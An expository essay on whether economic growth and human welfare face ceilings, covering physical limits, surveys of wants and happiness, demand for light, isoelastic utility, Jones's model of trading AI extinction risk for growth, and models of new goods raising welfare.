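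This forecast covers one country's power supply and holds efficiency at its 2024 level, so it doesn't limit what people could ever ask. Erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, a rule known as *Landauer's principle*. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that current systems use about 5 × 10¹⁹ times more energy per token than this minimum. They also argue that questions worth asking will be the scarce resource, and 2,200 a day is already far more than most people could think of.

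### If the physics is wrong

All these ceilings depend on current physics, and physicists have been wrong before. Two years before Einstein's first paper on relativity, Michelson was confident that the important laws of physics were already known.

Sandberg and Manheim admit they can't refute this objection, but offer two replies. New theories usually explain more without throwing out what the old ones got right, as when Einstein explained gravity further without abolishing it. And new physics has tended to add limits rather than remove them. Newton's mechanics had no maximum speed, for example, and relativity introduced one.

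The second reply is fairly good but not decisive. The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating lowered estimates of how much people could ever reach. But the discovery of nuclear energy greatly increased what they could do with a kilogram of fuel, and astronomers learned only in the 1920s that other galaxies exist. The numbers in this section could easily be wrong by many powers of ten.

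It is much less likely that there is no limit of any kind. People could keep settling new galaxies indefinitely only if dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, weakens in future or astronomers are wrong about it. Matter would also have to last for ever, but many theories predict that protons eventually decay. Even then, a civilization would control only a finite amount of matter at any time, and because it could not expand faster than light, that amount would grow no faster than t³. V(t) might then rise without limit, but with an ever-falling growth rate.

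Someone with an unbounded utility function can't ignore the small chance that value has no limit. As Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge, any positive probability of infinite value makes the expected value infinite, so expected value can no longer rank ordinary options. This is a serious problem for unbounded utility functions, but it isn't evidence that infinite value is available.

### How far away the ceilings are

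Two recent papers let us compare some physical limits with present levels. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) covers energy use. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) estimates how many elementary operations a civilization could perform per second if it used all its energy for them. For humanity with present-day logic gates, the number is about 10²⁸. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to get from the present level to the limit at 2% growth a year.

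| Limit | Multiple of present level | Years of 2% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy: all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 | 460 |
| Energy: the Sun's entire output | 2 × 10¹³ | 1,540 |
| Operations: present energy use, at the minimum energy per operation at room temperature | 5 × 10⁵ | 660 |
| Operations: roughly a star's output, at the minimum in the cold of space | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2,380 |
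| Operations: roughly a galaxy's output, at the same minimum | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3,540 |
| Operations: Gurses's "ultimate technology" | 2 × 10⁷⁶ | 8,870 |

The ultimate technology would run on the greatest power that physicists conjecture any single system could have, and would dump its waste into a black hole of nearly the largest possible size. Gurses says no real system reaches this point.

Some practical limits come sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that if energy use grew 2% a year and people generated the extra energy on Earth from sources such as fusion, waste heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in about 500 years. The galaxy rows of the table also leave out travel time. Under Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, sustaining that growth would require people to spread faster than light after about 2,100 years, when they would have settled everything within 150 light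 years.

Better technology also can't indefinitely increase the amount of computation we get from each unit of energy. Engineers have cut the energy per logic operation by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950. At room temperature, they can cut it by only another factor of about 500,000 before reaching the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could perform logic operations with less than this minimum, but they would still use at least that much energy per bit whenever they cleared memory for new results.

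None of these ceilings matters to a civilization that wants ten times today's capability. A civilization that wants as much as possible and grows at 2% a year would reach them in less time than has passed since people began farming, but by then it could be more than a trillion times as capable as we are.

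## Do people's wants run out?

The physical limits on growth are so far off that people's wants could easily run out first. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the most important wants would be satisfied within about a century.

### Keynes's forecast

Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever anyone else has, and relative needs, which come from the possibly insatiable desire to be superior to others. He thought that people would soon meet their absolute needs, in the sense that they would prefer to devote their "further energies to non-economic purposes". This is a weaker claim than saturation, because someone who won't work an extra hour for a better coat may still be glad of a discovery that makes better coats cheaper.

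Keynes expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times higher by 2030, provided there were no major wars and no large increase in population. He thought people might then work fifteen hours a week, mainly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do.

Keynes's forecast of living standards was about right, despite a major war and a large rise in population. Average incomes in Britain and the United States are roughly five times what they were in 1930. Working hours have fallen much less than he expected. Full-time employees worked a little under fifty hours a week when he wrote and work about forty now. If we include part-time workers and allow for holidays, British workers average about 1,500 hours a year, or 29 a week, which is nearly twice what he predicted.

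Keynes may still have been right about absolute needs. People might be working long hours to pay for positional goods, such as a house in the best neighbourhood, and he never expected people to have enough of those. They might want things that didn't exist in 1930, or enjoy their jobs, or be unable to find good jobs with short hours. To tell these explanations apart, we need more direct evidence about what people want.

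### How much money people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would need for it. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the respondent the richest person in the world.

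In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. Between 8% and 39% of people in each country wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. People in richer countries were no more likely to have limited wants than people in poorer ones, so these results give little sign that economic growth gradually satisfies people.

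Even these limited wants are far beyond what the world can now provide. The world's households own roughly $500 trillion. Giving $10 million to each of about eight billion people would take 160 times as much, which the world would need more than 250 years to reach at 2% annual growth. Multimillionaires today also spend some of their money on other people's time, such as a private chef's, and not everyone can have a chef unless machines do the cooking.

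CUSP reports that economists responded to the survey by citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 to argue that new wants replace satisfied ones. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reply that this conclusion came from highly selective parts of the data, which cover 11,865 people. The disagreement matters because the survey result and Easterlin's claim could both be true. Someone could honestly name $10 million today and $20 million after getting it. A survey taken at one time measures how much people think would be enough, which may differ from the amount that would actually satisfy them.

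### Does happiness stop rising with income?

Other researchers compare how people with different incomes feel. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt happy, sad or worried for much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off.

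Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and collected about 1.7 million answers on a sliding scale from "very bad" to "very good". Happiness rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise went with the same small increase in happiness for rich and poor. The slope was practically identical above and below $80,000. Killingsworth suggested that the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions. Well over 80% of high earners' answers were already at the top of the scale for positive feelings, so they had little room to report feeling better.

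Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to resolve their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they reanalysed the smartphone data and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, at an income of about $100,000. They suggested that money can't relieve some of the remaining causes of misery, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

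Even the smaller plateau may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint study assumed a threshold at $100,000 rather than estimating one from the smartphone data. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, the happiness of the least happy group kept rising with income up to at least $200,000. There were too few people above that level to tell whether the rise continued.

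The effect of income is small at every level. In the smartphone data, the typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. Income doubles about four times over that range, so each doubling goes with roughly 1.2 points. If this continued, someone at 65 points would need 28 more doublings, or about a thousand years of 2% growth, to reach 100. The ceiling at 100 comes from the scale, since nobody can report feeling better than "very good".

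Ordinary surveys include too few very rich people to reveal much about them. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note in *The Happiness of Millionaires* that fewer than 1% of respondents to one large American survey had incomes above $150,000. Killingsworth has since compared his sample with millionaires from around the world and with members of the Forbes list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

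This is roughly what a logarithmic relationship would produce, though it sounds as though money matters more at the top. Going from $20,000 to $75,000 takes about two doublings, and six more bring income to nearly $5 million. The comparison is also fairly rough, because it combines separate surveys and the Forbes data come from only 49 people who answered a questionnaire in the 1980s. As Killingsworth acknowledges, it doesn't prove that money made anyone more satisfied.

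In most of these studies, people with higher incomes are also richer than their neighbours, which complicates the question of saturation. If some of their happiness comes from being ahead, making everyone richer wouldn't produce that part of it. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, partly addresses this problem because it found that people's feelings improved as their own country's economy grew, and were also better in richer countries. It doesn't claim that growth caused the improvement.

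On the other hand, some people are very satisfied with little money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* surveyed 2,966 people in 19 communities, most with yearly monetary incomes below $1,000 per person. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and above 8 in four communities. Perhaps a good life needs much less capability than rich countries have. But people may also judge their lives by what they think is possible, in which case someone could give the same score before and after an enormous improvement. Either way, satisfaction scores are a poor measure of how much more capability could do for people.

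### What people buy as they get richer

Purchases are stronger evidence than survey answers. The German statistician Ernst Engel observed in 1857 that families spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. This is still true. The richest fifth of American households spend less than a tenth of their after-tax income on food, while the poorest fifth spend about a third. But the richest fifth spend roughly three times as many dollars on food as the poorest fifth, only partly because their households are larger. They can't eat three times as much, so they must be paying for quality, convenience and restaurants.

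Artificial light is easier to study than food because researchers can measure it in the same unit across centuries. A lumen-hour is one lumen of light for one hour, and a wax candle gives off about 13 lumens. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) estimates the price and use of light in Britain since the early eighteenth century, as well as the income and price *elasticities* of demand. An income elasticity of 0.5 means people use 5% more light when their income rises by 10%, and a price elasticity of 0.5 means they use 5% more when the price falls by 10%. The table shows these estimates, along with the share of income spent on light, which is price times quantity divided by income.

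| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (in 2000 pounds) | Lumen-hours per person | Share of income spent on light | Income elasticity | Price elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | 2.0% | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | 0.2% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

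In 1800 the average person used as much light in a year as a wax candle gives in a quarter of an hour a day. By 2000 the average person used about as much as two 60-watt bulbs burning day and night. (Fouquet and Pearson compare this to a 100-watt bulb lit for four hours a day, but such a bulb would have to be several times brighter than real ones.)

During the nineteenth century, light became a luxury, and people spent a growing share of their income on it. During the twentieth, its price fell a hundredfold and incomes rose fivefold, but people used only about fifty times as much light. If they had kept spending the same share, they would have used more than 500 times as much. This suggests that their want for light was gradually being satisfied.

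Using data from six continents, *The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) instead found that people spend about 0.72% of their income on light, both in England in 1700 and in modern cities. Total use of light is therefore close to 0.0072 times income divided by the price of light. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Cheaper light may encourage more use*, Tsao says there may be little reason to expect people to behave differently in future.

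The steady share is a good rule of thumb for data in which light use varies more than a hundred-thousandfold, but differences of two or three times are easy to overlook on such a wide range. By Tsao and colleagues' own figures, the British share fell from about 2.1% in 1900 to 0.3% in 2000. Fouquet and Pearson doubt that elasticities stay the same through every phase of economic development, and the British figures support them. Still, the data are uncertain. Tsao and colleagues estimate that the average Briton used 46 million lumen-hours in 2000, three and a half times Fouquet and Pearson's figure. Fouquet and Pearson also warn that their elasticities, which are averages over long periods, could be artefacts of their method.

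Tsao's group thinks the demand for light has a limit. Quoted in Per Square Mile's *Drowning in Light* (2014), they forecast that rich countries are approaching saturation in how brightly they light their surroundings, though the saturation point could be ten or more times the present level. Tsao (2017), in *The New World of Engineered SSL*, gives one reason it could be that high. Bright light in the morning helps regulate sleep and mood, and matching the daylight in which people evolved might require indoor lighting ten times brighter than today's. He also mentions indoor farming, which would use light for something other than seeing.

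### How fast extra consumption loses value

Economists often describe the declining value of extra consumption with *isoelastic utility*. If c is a person's consumption, then

u(c) = c^(1 − g) / (1 − g),

or the logarithm of c if g is exactly 1. The exponent g determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more unit is divided by 2 to the power g. If g is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If g is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

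The table shows how much utility a person gains by starting at a consumption of 1 and moving to a higher level.

| Exponent g | Consumption 2 | Consumption 10 | Consumption 100 | Consumption 1,000 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 | none |
| 1 (logarithm) | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |

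Utility has a ceiling whenever g is greater than 1. With g = 2, each doubling of consumption halves the remaining gap to that ceiling. Someone whose consumption rises tenfold therefore gets 90% of the utility they could ever gain from consuming more.

The same formula can describe a single good. If people spend only a small part of their income on something, and its value to them doesn't depend on what else they buy, the price elasticity of demand is 1/g. Spending a constant share of income on light therefore corresponds to g = 1, where every doubling of light is worth the same. Fouquet and Pearson put the price elasticity of light at 1.5 in 1850 and 0.6 in 2000. The 1850 figure corresponds to a g of about 0.7, so the benefit of more light would have no ceiling, while the 2000 figure corresponds to a g of about 1.7, which would mean there is one. So the exponent for one good can change a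 lot, even enough to cross 1.

For consumption as a whole, the evidence doesn't clearly show whether g is above or below 1. The happiness data fit a logarithm, which has no ceiling, but utility follows the same curve only if equal steps on the happiness scale are equal steps in utility. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, an online post about a model of the risks of AI, puts the measured value of g at about 1.5. Such estimates generally come from how people handle risk or trade off the present against the future. They cover only the incomes people actually have, and nobody has observed choices between being a thousand and a million times richer than today.

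### Buying more years

Even if consumption has a ceiling, people can still use new capability to live longer. In 2007 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones used this idea to explain why American health care spending rose from about 5% of national income in 1950 to about 15% in 2000. As people get richer, a third car adds little to any one year, but an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they already have.

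Suppose the value of a life is the number of years lived times the utility of each year, and the utility of a year, with g = 2, is 7 − 1/c. (The 7 sets the value of being alive relative to the value of consumption.) At a consumption of 1, a year is worth 6 and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1, so people would give up about six years' worth of consumption, spread over their lives, for one more year. At a consumption of 2, a year is worth 6.5, but an extra unit of consumption is worth only a quarter, so one more year is worth 26 units, or thirteen years' worth of consumption. Income has doubled, but the amount people would pay for a year has more than quadrupled, so it makes sense to spend a larger share of income on health.

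With logarithmic utility, the same doubling would raise the price of a year of life only from 6 to about 6.7 years' worth of consumption. So the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, the faster spending should shift towards longer life.

Hall and Jones projected that the best share of national income to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by mid-century, but the American share has mostly stayed around 17 or 18% since 2010. Their explanation may still be partly correct, but health spending also depends on insurance, doctors' pay and whether anyone has discovered treatments worth buying. However rich people are, they can't buy extra years of life if medical research isn't producing them at an affordable price.

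In this model, utility per year has a ceiling but lifetime utility doesn't, because people could always live longer. A civilization whose members had all the goods they could enjoy might still benefit greatly from biology that helped them live longer.

### Risking everything for more growth

People near the ceiling have little to gain from more consumption, but they could still lose their lives. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) applies this to advanced AI, which might greatly speed up economic growth but might also kill everyone. Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth.

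In a simple version of his model, using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People can stop using it at any time and keep the consumption they have reached. As before, a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. People choose the stopping time that maximizes the product of their chance of survival and the utility of their final consumption. If utility is logarithmic, it equals 6 + 0.1t after t years. Another year adds 0.1 but carries a 1% chance of losing the total, so people should stop when the total reaches 10, after 40 years.

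| Exponent g | Years of using AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of the starting level | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (logarithm) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

With logarithmic utility, becoming 55 times richer is worth a one in three chance that everybody dies, a result Jones calls "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". With g = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are less than 60% richer.

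The ceiling also limits the risk that growth could justify. With g = 2, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7, so people should refuse it if the chance of extinction were above one in seven. With logarithmic utility, a large enough increase in consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that people with bounded utility would be cautious even about a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosively fast.

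People should accept more risk from AI if it would also cure diseases. They would then be weighing one danger to their lives against another, so the low value of extra consumption would no longer determine how much risk they should accept.

The model counts only the lives of people weighing their own prospects, and the 1% risk is an assumption, not an estimate. But in the model, the decision depends heavily on g, which economists can't measure at consumption levels nobody has reached. Two people who agreed about what AI could do and how dangerous it was could reasonably disagree about whether to build it if they disagreed about how much being 55 times richer would improve their lives.

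### What light looked like in 1800

Most of this evidence suggests that people gain less and less from more of the same goods. People in rich countries would gain little from a hundred times as much bread or as many lamps. The happiness studies suggest that higher incomes still help a little, but rich people buy different things from poor people, so these studies don't show that more of the same goods would help.

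It is much harder to draw conclusions about goods that nobody has invented. Suppose an economist in 1800 had Fouquet and Pearson's figures. The share of income that people spent on light had fallen from about 1.2% in 1711 to 0.5%, and a 10% rise in income led people to use only 5% more light. The price elasticity of 1.2 suggested that people still wanted more light. But the economist could reasonably have thought that most people had nearly all they wanted, since they had enough to finish their chores and could save money on candles by going to sleep.

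Over the next two centuries, the use of light per person rose about 12,000-fold. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that once gas and kerosene lamps made good light affordable, people could work, study and socialize at night, which made them want still more light. Cheaper candles alone would not have caused this rise. In 1800 people wanted light for the uses they had then, which didn't include evening classes or factory night shifts.

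Similarly, people who say that $10 million would be enough are imagining what it buys today. A value of g estimated from present behaviour describes how quickly people tire of the goods they know. New goods could change the utility function, including its ceiling.

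## Can new kinds of goods raise the ceiling on welfare?

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell describes a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is horses. Each extra horse adds less than the one before, so people's welfare approaches a ceiling. Trammell thinks a middle-class person in a rich country today is better off than people could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. If he is right, new kinds of goods can raise that ceiling.

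Trammell imagines that everyone's horses multiply equally, then compares a middle-class member of the Horde with a middle-class person today. This excludes the feeling of being like Genghis Khan, which a person with a million horses would get from having more horses than other people. Someone might otherwise object that this feeling could make up for having no modern medicine.

His verdict is an intuition, but some real cases support it. Trammell and Jones (2026) note in *When GDP Misleads* that Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today.

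Economists often respond to such comparisons by saying that official figures understate how much consumption has grown. William Nordhaus proposed correcting them by asking how much extra income would compensate people for losing access to a new good. Trammell replies that sometimes no amount would be enough. He accepts that the method works for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, because people could already buy two ordinary loaves, but Rothschild could not have bought antibiotics at any price.

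### Ten kinds of goods or twenty

Trammell's model has N kinds of goods, all equally useful and equally expensive. A person with total consumption C divides it evenly and gets C/N of each. Utility from each good is isoelastic, with an exponent g above 1, so each good can contribute at most 1/(g − 1). The ceiling for all the goods together is N/(g − 1).

If g is 2, a quantity c of one good is worth 1 − 1/c, and total utility is

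N × (1 − N/C).

| Kinds of goods | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 19.6 | 19.96 | 20 |
| 100 | 25 | 90 | 99 | 100 |

With ten kinds of goods, a tenfold increase in consumption raises utility from 9 to 9.9. Adding ten more kinds, with no increase in consumption, raises it from 9 to 16, which is more than people with only ten kinds could ever reach.

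In Aghion and colleagues' model, quality can keep growing only because new product lines start at higher and higher levels. In Trammell's model, new goods don't need to be better than the old ones, as long as they are different.

But variety alone can't raise utility forever. With 100 kinds of goods and 100 units of total consumption, the formula would give zero, because one unit of any good is worth nothing in this example. People would do better to ignore half the goods and consume two units of each of the others, which gives a utility of 25. With total consumption of C, utility can never exceed C/4, however many kinds of goods exist. Utility grows without limit only if both variety and consumption do, so a physical limit on consumption would still put a ceiling on utility.

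### Why the new goods must be poor substitutes

Most growth models since 1990 also include new goods, but they usually treat goods as easy to substitute for one another. In one common version, consumption is the square of the sum of the square roots of the quantities. Someone who divides a total of C units evenly among N kinds of goods then has consumption of N × C. Twenty kinds with a total of 100 units give 2,000, as do ten kinds with 200. People can therefore always make up for missing kinds by having more of the others. If utility has a ceiling in such a model, new goods bring people closer to it but can't raise it.

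The difference comes from the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how much people shift their purchases towards a good when its relative price falls. It is 2 in the square-root model and 1/g in Trammell's. Because 1/g is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on a good as it gets cheaper. Real economies contain both sorts of goods, and Trammell suggests counting in N only those different enough to raise the ceiling.

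Romer (1993), in *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, asked why economists had studied new goods so little even though they had identified the basic issues more than 150 years earlier. He partly blamed the difficulty of the mathematics. He also thought people resist the idea that genuinely new things can happen at any time, because it implies that the present world results from a long string of chance outcomes.

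### Why people save as if they will want more

Trammell's model might also explain why different methods of estimating g give different values. People act as though g were high when they choose between safe and risky investments, but as though it were low when they decide how much to save, as if being richer later would hardly reduce the value of an extra dollar. Both behaviors make sense if people expect new kinds of goods to become available. Someone whose income tripled today might have little use for the extra money, but could have plenty of uses for it in thirty years.

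Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, and people's attitude to risk implies a g of 2 while their saving seems to imply a g of 1. In Trammell's model, the number of kinds of goods must then be growing by 1% a year. But people might also save more because they expect to develop expensive habits, or because they want to keep up with neighbours who are getting richer. Trammell doesn't claim that new goods are probably the main explanation.

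If new goods raise the ceiling, people should accept more danger for growth. In the earlier example from Jones's model of AI, a year's utility started at 6 and had a ceiling of 7, which justified at most a one in seven chance of extinction. If new goods raised the ceiling to 12, people could rationally accept a chance of up to one in two. Trammell points out that rich people with exciting new things to buy may spend less on safety. He suggests that people who care most about the long-term future might therefore want to slow the arrival of new products for a while, even though new products drive welfare in his model.

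### Could a market stop inventing?

In *Secular Satiation*, Saint-Paul (2017) studies an economy in which people can have all they want of any one good but always want more variety. Suppose a quantity c of a good is worth c − c²/2 points. The ideal quantity is then one unit, which is worth half a point, so ten goods can provide at most 5 points.

Suppose someone invents an eleventh good. If people spread the same ten units evenly over eleven goods, their utility rises to 5.45. They gain 0.50 from the new good and lose only 0.04 on the old ones, because they had almost no use for the last bit of each. For the same reason, a planner who wanted to maximize welfare would never leave people satiated with everything they had, because diverting some effort to invention would barely reduce their utility from existing goods.

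Saint-Paul shows that a market might leave people satiated. A company compares the cost of developing a good with its future profits, which depend partly on the interest rate. Prices reflect production costs even when nobody has any use for another unit of anything, so the company can't tell from them how little people would lose by giving up some of the old goods. If interest rates are too high for development to be profitable, invention stops.

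The number of new goods invented can depend on what people expect. If they expect many new goods, they save more to buy them later, which lowers interest rates and makes invention profitable. If they expect few or none, they save less, and the expectation can come true.

This trap may be easier to escape than the model suggests. In the model, competition from imitators keeps innovators from charging more for a new good than for an old one. Real customers who were tired of existing goods might pay a lot for a new one, at least until others copied it. Saint-Paul also finds that invention can't stop permanently if productivity keeps growing, because interest rates would fall until new goods became profitable. People might then have all they wanted of every existing good, but their welfare would still rise as new ones arrived.

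Saint-Paul finds that if people can also choose their working hours, the same economy could become either a "leisure society" or a "consumption society". In a leisure society, people come close to having enough of every good on sale and working time falls towards zero, much as Keynes imagined. In a consumption society, hours stay constant, and both output and the number of goods grow faster. Saint-Paul suggests that Europe and America may have settled on different paths.

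### Food and string quartets

Growth in real gross domestic product (GDP) can be a very misleading guide to whether welfare is levelling off. Statisticians calculate it by averaging the growth rates of different goods, weighted by the share of spending on each. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, the output of which grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, which grow in number by 1% a year once people have a reasonable number of them.

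For example, suppose a quantity c of either good is worth c/(1 + c), so the value of each has a ceiling of 1. The table compares an economy with 10 units of food to one that also has 1 unit of string quartets.

| | Welfare at the start | Welfare after 100 years | GDP growth at the start | GDP growth after 100 years | GDP after 100 years, as a multiple of the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
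| Food only | 0.91 | 0.999 | 5% | 5% | 130 |
| Food and string quartets | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.0% | 1.02% | 3.5 |

People in the second economy have as much food as people in the food-only economy, and they have music too. But as food becomes plentiful, its price falls and nearly all spending goes to string quartets, so the average growth rate drops towards 1%. If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall, even though people would have exactly what people in the food-only economy have.

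GDP can also mislead in the other direction. In the long run, the second economy's welfare approaches its ceiling of 2, while its GDP grows by 1% a year forever. So we can't tell whether welfare is levelling off from whether GDP growth is slowing or steady.

Statisticians can correct some faults in GDP. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that includes the benefits of new and free goods. They estimate the value of Facebook and smartphone cameras from experiments in which people make real choices. Trammell thinks such measures could fix the problems they address but not this one, which arises because people spend money on different things as they get richer.

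He doesn't deny that people in countries with a higher GDP usually live better. At any one time, rich countries can afford more of the same goods that poor countries buy. His claim is about possible futures. For example, if a fixed number of researchers divide their time among n goods, and each good improves by 5/n per cent a year, then inventing more goods makes people better off but slows GDP growth.

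In a comment on Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Jess Riedel argues that novelty has little to do with the slowdown in GDP growth. Growth would slow in the same way if string quartets had always been possible but nobody wanted any until they had enough food. This seems right about GDP, since the slowdown comes from the shape of the utility function. But novelty still matters for the ceiling on welfare, because welfare stays below 1 for people who don't know how to make the second good.

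### A steady trickle of new goods

*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023, revised October 2025) shows that GDP can grow at a steady percentage rate even if inventors introduce only a constant number of new goods each year. In most growth models, steady growth requires the quantity, quality or variety of goods to grow exponentially. In Horii's model, a product gets cheaper quickly when it is new and more slowly as it ages. People gradually move their spending to newer products, so goods whose prices are still falling fairly fast always dominate the average.

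In one of Horii's examples, productivity in making the newest goods rises by 4% a year, and GDP grows by 2% a year forever. Utility rises by the same *amount* each year, because every new good eventually adds about as much utility as every other. This is the steady growth in the last row of the first section's table, where capability has no ceiling but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

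The same values imply that in less than 200 years people would have so many new goods that no amount of money spent on today's goods could make someone as well off as they would be. Horii asks whether readers would agree to live 200 years ago with an unlimited budget. If they wouldn't, the gain since then is infinite when measured in money, even though it is finite in utility.

Horii's result depends on a constant number of researchers finding new goods at a constant rate. If each new good takes more research than the last, as the evidence on research productivity suggests it might, the same number of researchers will find new goods more and more slowly. In his model, products also keep getting cheaper without limit, though at a slowing rate, and physics may not allow prices to fall forever.

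### Are new goods different enough?

Many new products provide more of what people already have, rather than a new kind of good like antibiotics. *New Products*, by Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, estimates the value of new products from how share prices reacted when companies announced them between 2002 and 2021. A small minority of the announcements account for most of the gains.

Recorded music is another example. Aguiar and Waldfogel, in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, explain that easier access to many obscure songs may add little, because one song can often substitute for another. More songs can still help if nobody knows in advance which will be good, by giving people more chances to find an excellent one. This is an improvement within one kind of good, like taking the best of many draws in the search models.

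Horii also considers goods that replace older ones. A smartphone does most of what a pocket calculator did, so the calculator's contribution to welfare is now part of the smartphone's. In the extreme case, people lose interest in old goods, as with fashions. GDP then keeps growing as new goods arrive, but utility stays flat. Horii notes that advertising can raise measured growth in this way even if the appeal of the new goods is an illusion.

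People may even buy a new product that makes them worse off as a group. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues study TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, and point out that people who stay off social media may suffer from being left out. They could be willing to pay for an account and still prefer a world where nobody had one. High demand for a new good is therefore weak evidence that it has raised welfare.

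The evidence that some new goods raise the ceiling is mostly indirect. Saint-Paul cites research by Moneta and Chai on how British households' spending changes with income. In 1968, spending on leisure services stopped rising above a certain income, but in later data this peak had disappeared. Saint-Paul thinks this is probably because the category had come to include more kinds of leisure, though he acknowledges that price changes can also alter how spending varies with income.

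Trammell guesses that today's goods can raise welfare only so far, that future goods could raise it further, and that new goods have already done this many times. This is hard to dispute for medicine but less clear for entertainment and gadgets, partly because people in some small-scale societies are very satisfied with their lives without much money to spend on such things.

### Finding the time

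New goods can't help people who have no time to use them. Suppose someone has 2,000 free hours a year, and spending h hours on a pastime is worth 1 − 10/h, so a pastime is only worthwhile if it gets more than ten hours. This is Trammell's model with hours in place of consumption. Splitting the time equally among ten pastimes gives a total utility of 9.5, among fifty gives 37.5, and among a hundred gives 50. With a hundred, each pastime gets twenty hours, and splitting the time among any more would lower the total.

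This limit is much stricter than the one on consumption, because economic growth can multiply what people own but can't add hours to a day. If people worked less and had 4,000 free hours a year instead of 2,000, the maximum number of pastimes would double to 100, but a second doubling would take more hours than people are awake. Longer lives would help more, because someone who lived for centuries could take up new pastimes after tiring of the old ones.

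Some of the most valuable goods take hardly any time to use. A vaccine takes a few minutes and can add decades of life, and air conditioning improves hours that people were going to spend anyway. But the number of such goods may be limited, since a body has only so many diseases to cure and a room has a most comfortable temperature.

A larger range of goods also helps people who try only a small part of it. Nobody could read a million books, but readers can choose the ones that suit them best, so new books raise welfare by making a typical hour of reading better. If there is a limit to how good an hour of reading can be, this benefit will eventually run out.

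### Does each new kind add less?

In Trammell's model, every new kind of good raises the ceiling by the same amount. Suppose instead that the first kind is worth at most 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Ten kinds then have a combined ceiling of 2.9, a thousand have 7.5 and a million have 14.4. The ceiling still rises without limit, but extremely slowly. If each kind is worth half as much as the one before, the combined ceiling stays below 2 points however many kinds are invented.

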